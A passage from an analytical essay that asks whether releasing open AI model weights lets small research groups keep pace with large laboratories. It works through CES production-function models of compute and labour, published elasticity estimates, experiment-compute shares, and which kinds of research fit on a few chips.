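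The attention mechanism is an old example. Researchers in Bremen and Montreal published it in 2014 as a way for a translation program to look back at the most relevant words in the source sentence. Three years later a team at Google built the Transformer around it. Anyone could use the idea, but the companies that could afford large training runs got the most from it.

DeepSeek is a more recent case. Epoch AI cites two of its methods as products of good research taste. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information a model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the scores. DeepSeek benefited first. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute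 to train as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative. Competitors also benefited, as when Moonshot used MLA in K2, the predecessor of K3. DeepSeek is short of compute only by comparison with companies like OpenAI, and has far more than a university group.

Cases like these probably understate how much the largest laboratories gain. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced innovations in language models to their earliest publication, then checked the papers on the ten largest publicly documented models for their use. This method works only if developers describe their models in detail, and the makers of closed models now say much less about theirs.

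Publication may not close the gap between the small groups and a large laboratory. Suppose that each useful discovery makes training 5% more efficient. The laboratory makes 20 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while all the small groups together make ten and publish them. The laboratory can use 30 discoveries and each small group ten, so the laboratory's training efficiency rises relative to theirs by a factor of $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, in a year. If a released model doubles what the small groups find, each of them can use 20 discoveries, but the laboratory can use 40, and the factor is unchanged. Both sides can use the published discoveries, so the factor depends only on the secret ones. If agents also raise the laboratory's secret discoveries from 20 to 30, the factor rises to about 4.3.

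The example ignores delays, which could disadvantage small groups. Zuckerberg says competitors copy innovations within months, yet he considers even a two-month lead incredibly valuable. Epoch AI points out that a company copying an idea still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader moves on.

Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from experience. He gives open models a small chance of overtaking closed ones, and only if progress stalls or someone makes a scientific breakthrough and hides it from the leading laboratories. He thinks the gap is more likely to grow, because progress now comes from combining many small and medium improvements, which favours large organisations.

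None of this weakens Artzi's argument for open models in academic research, which requires only that academics gain in absolute terms. Anyone who expects a release to narrow the gap between small and large groups has to show that agents would multiply the small groups' discoveries by a much larger factor, even though those groups have far fewer chips for testing what the agents propose.

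## Whether AI labour can make up for missing experiment compute

How much a small group gains from a release depends on how well AI labour can replace experiment compute. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of trade-off, and people debating whether AI could rapidly improve itself have adopted it.

### A formula with a ceiling

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES function:

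$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

For AI research, $Y$ is the pace at which algorithms improve, $K$ is experiment compute, and $L$ is cognitive labour from people or AI research agents. ($K$ stood for inference compute in the earlier formula for effective researchers, but here it covers only the chips that run experiments.) $K$ and $L$ are measured relative to today's levels, so today $K = L = 1$ and $Y = 1$. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter compared with labour. The exponent $r$ determines how well one can substitute for the other.

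Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$, instead of $r$. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to staff by about $\sigma$ per cent. The two inputs are complements if $\sigma$ is below 1 (a negative $r$) and substitutes if it is above 1 (a positive $r$). At $\sigma = 1$, where $r = 0$, the formula becomes $Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$.

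A negative $r$ puts a ceiling on research speed. If chips stay fixed while labour grows without limit, $L^{r}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = a^{1/r}K$$

The case $r = -1$ with $a = 0.5$ describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments, one after the other. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would take as long as before, so the project could at most double its speed. This limit rises quickly as $r$ gets closer to zero. The table gives the research speed with $a = 0.5$ and chips fixed at today's level.

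| $r$ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| -0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| -0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

The difference between an $r$ of -0.4 and an $r$ of 0 hardly matters for a group whose labour rises tenfold, but it matters a great deal for a laboratory that can run a thousand agents for every researcher it used to employ.

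The weight $a$ also matters, though it gets less attention. At $r = -0.4$, the ceiling is about 20 if $a$ is 0.3 but only 2.4 if $a$ is 0.7.

### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Epoch AI made a well-known argument for a low ceiling in an essay on whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. It said there was "no good estimate" of the elasticity for AI research, so it looked to other industries for a rough idea. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to an $r$ of about -0.4. Epoch AI thought complementarity this strong would end the acceleration before software became even ten times as efficient.

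Tom Davidson quotes and answers the essay in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. He calculates that $r = -0.4$ would let AI software improve at most about six times as fast as today, and that progress would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. He cannot tell how Epoch AI arrived at its own figure. The other economic estimates of $r$ that he has heard of run from -1.2 to -0.15, which put the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

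Davidson gives these estimates little weight. Economists typically measure $r$ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but AI research agents could change that ratio by factors of thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and he notes that economists use it more because it is mathematically convenient than because evidence supports its exact shape.

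Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms have too few machines for everyone when labour suddenly becomes plentiful, but over the years they invent ways of working that suit the new balance. Davidson thinks that fast AI agents could reorganise research in days or weeks. This is a guess, since finding out which new way of working is better may itself take many experiments.

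His objection about quality seems stronger. The factory estimates compare more workers with fewer, and don't cover smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times. A better model supplies better labour as well as more of it, which is a good reason to expect a release to matter. But this doesn't show who gains more, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same quality.

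Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if compute is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are useful, so the disagreement is then about how large useful experiments have to be.

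Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he calls anything below thirtyfold "kinda implausible". They could generate better ideas, design better experiments, stop bad runs early and optimise every piece of software. He infers from this intuition about the ceiling on speed that $r$ is most likely between -0.2 and 0, so that range cannot serve as evidence for a high ceiling. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

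The objection most relevant to small groups is that AI can improve by several routes, each with its own $r$. Some routes need large training runs, while others, such as better software around a finished model, need few chips. Davidson argues that researchers will choose the routes where plentiful labour helps most. A university group is freer to do this than a company that has to train the next frontier model, so its $r$ could be closer to zero than the company's, but it may work on problems that matter less for the frontier.

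Researchers' guesses provide a rough check on Davidson's range. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), report a survey that asked five AI researchers to imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. Their estimates of the overall speed-up convert to about 10 times faster software progress, while their estimates of its separate sources combine to about 28 times. With $a = 0.5$, the CES formula gives 4.8 times at $r = -0.4$, 10 times at $r = -0.2$ and 30 times at $r = 0$, so the two results nearly match the ends of Davidson's range. This is weak evidence, however, because only five people answered and their estimates nearly tripled when the question was asked differently.

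The same paper cites interviews in which AI researchers said that they would make about 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. The formula with $a = 0.5$ predicts a much larger loss, 68% at $r = 0$ and 76% at $r = -0.4$. If the researchers are right, experiments should have a weight below a half, and a group with a tenth of the chips per person is not at a severe disadvantage. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and a university group may have a thousandth of a laboratory's chips. If $r$ is negative, each further tenfold cut slows progress by a larger proportion than the one before.

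Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise the effective compute behind AI training 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What four laboratories did as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one firm in one year. (The spans of years they list for the four add up to 25.) Their idea was to watch how the laboratories changed their mix of chips and staff as the relative price of the two changed. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix, the CES formula implies

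$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ their wage and $p$ the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, so staff stand for all cognitive labour.

They found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. In a second model they replaced experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run,

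$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

where $T$ is the compute used in training its models and $x$ is a bonus for being able to learn from smaller runs. Training compute then enters the equation as well:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

This time the estimated elasticity was -0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and compute are perfect complements.

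These results imply very different gains for a recipient of released weights. With chips fixed and $a = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 35 times faster if the elasticity is 2.58, but no faster if it is zero.

The two models give different results for the same history because they use different prices. The first uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages over the decade while laboratories bought far more compute per employee. In that model, the increase shows that laboratories are willing to replace people with compute. The second uses the price of a whole near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so much. If laboratories could easily replace experiments with people, they should have moved away from experiments as these became more expensive. They did not, so in the second model the two are complements.

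Much depends on experiment compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. They call this the coarsest of their variables. $K$ is therefore always $T/3$, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The second equation then has training compute on both sides, and once that cancels, only the number of staff is left to explain. Its almost perfect fit to the data is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The first equation has a related problem, since it in effect measures how training compute per employee grew, and laboratories had reasons to train larger models that were unrelated to the price of labour.

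The one-third figure may also be very inaccurate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%, though the two figures may define training differently. An error that was the same every year would change only the constant, not the elasticities. But if laboratories ran many more experiments per final run in 2024 than in 2016, both elasticities could be wrong, especially the second.

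Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways. With data from 2020 onwards the elasticities were 1.49 and -0.77, and with DeepMind alone they were 2.30 and almost exactly zero. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. The uncertainty around that estimate includes 1. If it is correct and $a = 0.5$, the ceiling is more than 300 times today's speed, so it makes little practical difference to most recipients.

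They do not choose between the models. The first uses better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, which fell from 2.58 to about zero. Both models also assume that all researchers are equally good, so Davidson's point about quality remains unanswered.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, returned to the question in September 2026 and called the findings inconclusive. They avoid the elasticity of substitution and instead study how much research speeds up with each gain in model capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a pooled benchmark score.

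Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about as fast as research effort, with each roughly tripling in a year. Based on their estimate of how the index rises with compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. For the feedback loop to keep accelerating without more chips or people, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15%.

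Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and did not clearly speed up engineers' work. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect that the gain per point has been increasing and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

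It is hard to say how far the 9% falls short. The fourfold gain is in labour, which is only one of the inputs. With that gain, $a = 0.5$ and no extra experiment compute, the CES formula gives a research speedup of 1.8 times at $r = -0.4$ or 2 times at $r = 0$, which is about 4% per point. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of AI development is included. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%.

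The calibration assumes that someone trains the better model, so it does not account for whether recipients of released weights can afford to do so. Recipients who cannot afford to train it get a single improvement from the release, however strong the loop is. Those who can afford it could start their own loop from the released model.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds the question close to balanced. In its model, an acceleration needs AI to take over more kinds of research task and also to become cheaper to run on those it already does. Both improved fast enough in 49% of the simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls a serious limitation. It is still useful for comparing recipients because AI labour in it grows with the chips that run it, as in the earlier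 formula for effective researchers.

### From one laboratory to many recipients

None of these authors applies the CES formula to a release. The comparisons below are inferences from it, and the quantities are invented.

Suppose two recipients do research at the same speed before a release. One has few chips and many researchers ($K = 1$, $L = 4$), and the other has many chips and few researchers ($K = 4$, $L = 1$). With $a = 0.5$ and $r = -0.4$, both start at $Y = 1.8$. If both then had unlimited labour, the first would speed up about 3.1 times, to a ceiling of 5.7, and the second about 12.4 times, to a ceiling of 22.6. The recipient with four times the chips would end up four times as fast. This holds at any negative $r$, because the ceiling $a^{1/r}K$ is proportional to chips.

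Organisations with more chips per researcher have more to gain from AI labour, so a large organisation does not always have the most to gain in proportion. If the rival laboratory described earlier, with 20 chips per researcher, is the standard case of $K = L = 1$, then at $r = -0.4$ its research could speed up by a factor of at most 5.7. The maximum is 4.6 for the university group, with 13 chips per researcher, and almost 39 for a start-up with five researchers and 2,000 chips, or 400 per researcher.

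Real recipients get a limited amount of labour, so the outcome depends heavily on what they had before. In the earlier example, if one copy of K3 on eight chips can serve ten agents, a release takes the university group from five researchers to fifteen people and agents, and the laboratory from 10,000 to 12,000. At $r = -0.4$, the group's research speeds up by about 43% and the laboratory's by 9%. At $r = 0$, where labour substitutes more easily for compute, the figures are 62% and 9%. The group gains ground in both cases because its labour triples while the laboratory's rises by a fifth. Easier substitution makes a larger difference to the recipient whose labour grows by the larger proportion, which here is the group.

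Such a group cannot go on gaining ground in this way as models improve. Once agents do nearly all the thinking on both sides, labour depends on chips. Let a recipient have $G$ chips, use a share $s$ of them to run agents and the rest for experiments. By the earlier formula for effective researchers, its labour is $sGC^{\gamma}$, with $C$ and $\gamma$ as before. Putting this into the CES formula gives

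$$Y = \left[a\big((1-s)G\big)^{r} + (1-a)\big(sGC^{\gamma}\big)^{r}\right]^{1/r} = G\left[a(1-s)^{r} + (1-a)\big(sC^{\gamma}\big)^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

The number of chips factors out, and the expression left in the brackets is the same for all recipients who run the same weights and split their chips in the same way. A recipient with 100 times the chips therefore puts 100 times as much effort into research, whatever the elasticity. There is some reason to assume the same split, since the best value of $s$ does not depend on $G$. At $r = 0$ and $a = 0.5$, for instance, every recipient does best with half its chips on agents and half on experiments.

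The laboratory starts with about 2,500 times the university group's research effort. The first release narrows that to about 1,900 times at $r = -0.4$. As agents take over the thinking, the ratio rises towards 3,125, the ratio of the laboratory's chips to the group's, so the group ends up further behind than it started.

A hundred times the research effort brings less than a hundred times the progress, because some of the parallel work is duplicated. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a recipient with 100 times the chips of another progresses only $100^{0.5} = 10$ times as fast. Forethought uses an exponent of 0.6, which gives about 16 times. In one of its calculations, duplication wastes thinking but not experiments, and the advantage is about 40 times. The advantage is large in every version and does not depend on $r$.

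These diminishing returns could favour many small groups, but duplicated work would reduce the advantage. At an exponent of 0.5, one hundred groups with a hundredth of the laboratory's chips each would move at a tenth of its speed, and together they would make ten times its progress if they never repeated each other's work. Groups that do not know about each other's failed experiments probably repeat more work than teams inside one company do. A laboratory that could get the same benefit by splitting itself into a hundred independent teams would presumably do that.

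The assumption that human labour is negligible also matters. Tadepalli shows that if agents cannot do some kinds of task, even unlimited AI labour can only multiply what people achieve by a limited factor. With his elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, that factor is about six if agents can do half of all research tasks. Five people could then do the work of 30 researchers, and a laboratory of 10,000 people could do the work of 59,000. At this limit the laboratory's lead equals the ratio of staff, 2,000 to one, so the small group is at a disadvantage in both people and chips.

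Even if AI labour could easily substitute for experiment compute, it would close the gap between recipients only if they didn't have to spend chips on that labour. The table shows how much more research effort a recipient with 100 times the chips can produce, first if both have the same practically unlimited labour and then if each has to run its agents on its own chips.

| Value of $r$ | Same unlimited labour for both | Each runs agents on its own chips |
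|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100 times | 100 times |
| Zero, with $a = 0.5$ | 10 times | 100 times |
| Positive | about the same | 100 times |

How easily AI labour can replace experiments therefore determines whether there is a ceiling on what labour can achieve with a given number of chips, but it does not by itself favour small groups. Even if Davidson is right about $r$, or Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 2.58 is right, a university would still fall behind in proportion to how few chips it has, because the labour that replaces experiments also needs chips. A small group could catch up only if $r$ were positive and agents needed so little compute that the group could run as many as it could use.

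## How large useful AI experiments have to be

The comparisons so far assume that a small group learns as much from an hour of chip time as a large laboratory does, which is true only if small experiments are useful. If researchers learn little from runs less than a hundredth the size of the largest ones, the university group with 64 chips will find out almost nothing about how to build a better large model, however many agents it has. The group could still do useful research, despite its shortage of chips, if researchers can learn most of the same things from tiny runs.

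### Why a small test can mislead

Researchers rarely try a new idea on a full-sized model first. They train one small model with the idea and one without it, and see which predicts text better for the same compute. The improvement may shrink or vanish in a large model, because the idea may make up for a weakness that large models do not have, or may speed up the early part of training, which is most of a short run but very little of a long one.

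In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute use most of it to train larger models rather than to train on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, and later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan's team had trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how much compute the older rule wastes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations it wastes almost nothing, so a test of that size would not have shown which rule was better. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, the budget they assume for 2023, the older rule needs 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

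An idea may do nothing for small models, or even make them worse, and help only large ones. Researchers who test it only on a small model drop it, and the mistake is hard to notice because they never see the idea work on a large one.

Extrapolation reduces both risks. Researchers train models of several sizes with and without the idea, draw a line through each set of results, and extend the lines to the size they care about. They have to assume that the lines stay straight.

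### Tests at a thousandth of the size

Whitfill and Wu count the near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run as $E = xK/T$, where $K$ is its compute for research, $T$ is the compute for its final training run, and $x$ is a bonus for extrapolating from smaller experiments. In their example, $K$ equals $T$, so the laboratory can run one experiment as large as the final training run. If results carry over from runs a thousandth as large, $x$ is 1,000 and the same chips can run 1,000 tests.

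The effect on the three recipients depends on the size of the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The table assumes that the largest run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and that each recipient spends half its chips on experiments, as before. Newer runs may well be larger.

| Size of each test | University group, 64 chips | Start-up, 2,000 chips | Rival laboratory or state, 200,000 chips |
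|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | one in 780 years | one in 25 years | one in 3 months |
| A hundredth | one in 8 years | one in 3 months | 33 a month |
| A thousandth | one in 9 months | 3 a month | 330 a month |
| A hundred-thousandth | 11 a month | 330 a month | 33,000 a month |

In every row the laboratory runs 3,125 times as many tests as the university group, so better extrapolation does not change the ratio between them, but it does affect whether the university group can do this kind of research at all. If useful tests have to be a hundredth of full size, the group's first result would probably take longer than a doctorate. If they can be a hundred-thousandth, the group can run enough tests to sustain a research programme, and the laboratory may have more chip time than ideas worth testing.

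Whitfill and Wu do not estimate $x$, because a fixed value changes neither their elasticities nor the conditions for AI progress to feed on itself. But $x$ would matter if AI became better than people at extrapolating from small runs. An agent that has studied thousands of training curves might predict from a run 1/100,000 the size of the full one what a person could predict only from a run 1/1,000 the size. Everyone who downloaded its weights would get the same increase in $x$, but it would help the smallest groups most, because they would go from no usable tests to a few.

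### Where the research chips go

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports of documents shown to investors, which listed 3 billion dollars for training compute and 1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought 2 billion of research compute in 2024, for a total of 5 billion. It put the cost of the final runs behind OpenAI's releases at roughly half a billion, so most of what OpenAI called training must have been something else. This probably explains why Whitfill and Wu, who used the reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute, arrived at a much lower figure for experiment compute.

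The total is approximate because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year. The pattern seems to have continued. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations it took to train each model the two companies released, converted the operations to dollars, and matched each cost to the developer's spending a few months before the release.

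| Developer | Research and development compute, over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 216 million dollars | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 141 million dollars | 22.6% |

Without MiniMax's video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, its share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle between jobs and after crashes more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

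The Allen Institute for AI develops its Olmo models in the open, so the compute used to build them can be counted more directly. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development, including failed runs, took 82.2% of the compute for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Earlier work on projects that were mostly pre-training put the share at around half.

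These shares show that developers buy a lot of experiment compute, but not how large the individual runs are. People nevertheless often cite them as evidence that research needs large experiments. OpenAI could have spent the rest of its budget repeating all of its final runs about nine times, or running 9,000 sets of experiments at a thousandth of the size. Some of that money went to generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, rather than to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list the breakdown of experiment compute among the things that companies could usefully publish.

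A company behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments, and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If even followers still spend over three quarters of their research compute on trial and error, a recipient of released weights will probably need a good deal of compute for trial and error too.

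### Gains that grow with the training run

An experiment by Gundlach and colleagues supports Epoch AI's point that the Transformer saves more compute as training runs grow. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. With generous allowances for those they could not test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was a factor of about 76.

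To look for the rest, they trained Transformers and LSTMs, the earlier design that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the curve

$$\ell - \ell_{\min} = b\,T^{-\alpha}$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts text, $\ell_{\min}$ is the error that no model can avoid, $T$ is training compute, and $b$ and $\alpha$ depend on the design. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows in proportion to $T^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $T^{1.39}$. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which grows as $T^{0.39}$, so it increases about 2.4-fold whenever the training run becomes ten times as large.

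Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of about 8 times at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one, and they estimate about 77 times for the training budgets of 2017. By extrapolating to 2023 budgets and adding the better rule for dividing compute between model and text, they can explain a gain of about 3,360 times. Together, this rule and the change measured in the runs account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth more at larger scale.

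Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. These rates correspond to gains of about 100-fold and 22,000-fold over eleven years. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct corresponds to 2.1 times a year. After five years, a frontier developer would have gained 13 times as much from better algorithms as a small one if frontier progress were 2.5 times a year, or about five times as much if it were 2.1, even if every discovery were public.

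Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is tens of thousands of times as large as their biggest runs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the direction of the effect seems fairly safe, because other researchers had found steeper improvement with Transformers in speech recognition.

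Two details of the study favour small groups. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four parts of a modern Transformer to their older forms, the exponent hardly changed (0.089 instead of 0.093). Ordinary improvements to activation functions or normalisation therefore seem to be worth about the same at any size, and a university can measure them reliably. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. That was enough to detect a difference in slope between two designs, although the researchers already knew from history which designs to compare.

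Cunningham and colleagues draw out what this could mean for someone with a fixed number of chips. In an extreme case they write

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $C$ is the model's capability and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 100 changes nothing for a developer stuck at $T = 10$, while a developer at $T = 100$ goes from 1,000 to 10,000. In such a world, AI research agents could make brilliant discoveries and a recipient with few chips would gain nothing from them.

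They also give a reason to doubt that the world must be like that. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. Researchers who expected their clusters to stay the same size would look for algorithms that do more with small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A release might increase this kind of research, since it gives agents to many groups that cannot scale up.

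### Ten years with fewer large experiments

The best argument that size matters less comes from Davidson's Forethought essay. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, which he takes to be those using, for example, 1% of a laboratory's compute. He argues that if such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

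The argument is good, but it has at least two gaps. Davidson counts the experiments that the whole world could run, but most of the progress may have come from a few companies whose share of the chips was rising, so the number that a single one of them could run may have stayed the same or grown. The yearly figures needed to check this are missing, which is why Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio.

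It is also unclear whether progress stayed steady. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A Transformer of fixed design, trained on more compute every year, appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM and not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the measured progress of the last decade may therefore come from larger runs rather than new discoveries. If so, a shortage of experiments of the right size could have slowed discovery without showing up in the overall figures.

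A fixed small target avoids part of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues say, without citing a source, that the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is much faster than the 1.5-fold a year they take from Gundlach and colleagues for small scale. But the first figure is for training time and the second is for the number of operations, and code that keeps chips busier cuts the time without changing the number of operations. People may also have tuned their methods to this one target. Even so, a 700-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that small-scale research has stopped producing improvements.

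### What agents find on a few chips

Cunningham and colleagues describe the clearest 2026 experiment with agents on small training runs, in which METR set an agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR compared the agent's speedup per dollar with that of people, estimating from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agent's costs included its own inference and the chips for its experiments. METR rechecked the agent's intermediate solutions, and the person who runs the contest judged whether they were good enough to accept.

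The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for longer. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to someone picking the low apples from a tree. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact point where its progress slowed may not mean much.

At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys about 60 chip-days, which the university group uses up in two days. A laboratory that spent a hundred times as much on the same task would have found little more. Diminishing returns therefore narrow the gap between recipients on any one small problem, although the laboratory can work on thousands of problems at once.

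It is harder to tell whether the improvements also work in larger models. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly, and Anthropic's speedup test used only a small model. These experiments show that agents can do research on small models with little compute, but not how much of that research helps with large ones.

Some discoveries avoid the problem because they don't change the model. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. If a change makes training code faster without altering its results, a researcher can confirm the speedup by timing the code, without training a model to completion. But the benefit still depends on how much training one does. Saving 1% of the monthly experiment budget frees about ten chip-days for the university group and 30,000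 for the laboratory with 200,000 chips, which is more than the group would use in two and a half years.

### Which research fits on 64 chips

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster or getting better results from a finished model, and least where checking takes many, as in designing architectures. They do not give chip counts, so the ranking below, from fewest chips to most, is an inference from their distinction and the experiments described above.

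| Kind of research | What a test involves | What the 64-chip group can do | What takes a laboratory's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools around the model | Running the model on tasks with and without the change | Nearly all of it | Trials on thousands of long tasks |
| Inference efficiency | Timing the code and checking the answers | Most of it, on one copy of K3 | Serving a model across thousands of chips |
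| Fine-tuning | Short training on chosen examples | Small models, and perhaps small add-ons to K3 | Retraining all of K3's weights, many times over |
| Reinforcement learning | Many attempts at each problem, then training on the graded attempts | Small models on tasks with checkable answers | The same for a model of K3's size |
| Pre-training data | Training the same model on different collections of text | Comparisons of small models | Confirming the choice on a frontier run |
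| Architecture | Training several designs at several sizes | Finding candidates and measuring slopes | Showing that a design still wins at full size |

Research on tools requires a running model but no training. Research on inference efficiency takes nearly as little compute, since one copy of K3 needs eight chips and wrong answers are immediately apparent. A group could have its agents do both kinds of research and finish projects that a large laboratory would recognise as useful.

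The number of chips needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model. A group with 64 chips can fully train small models. With K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, it could probably train only small sets of added weights, because full training requires holding several more numbers in memory for each parameter.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, takes more chips than one might expect for a late stage of development. Morrison and colleagues found that post-training the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 took 17 times as much energy as post-training the versions that only follow instructions, mainly because the model had to generate so many attempts. Small runs are also a poorer guide here. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published few rules for how reinforcement learning scales, so a group that gets a good result on a small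 model has little basis for predicting results at a larger scale.

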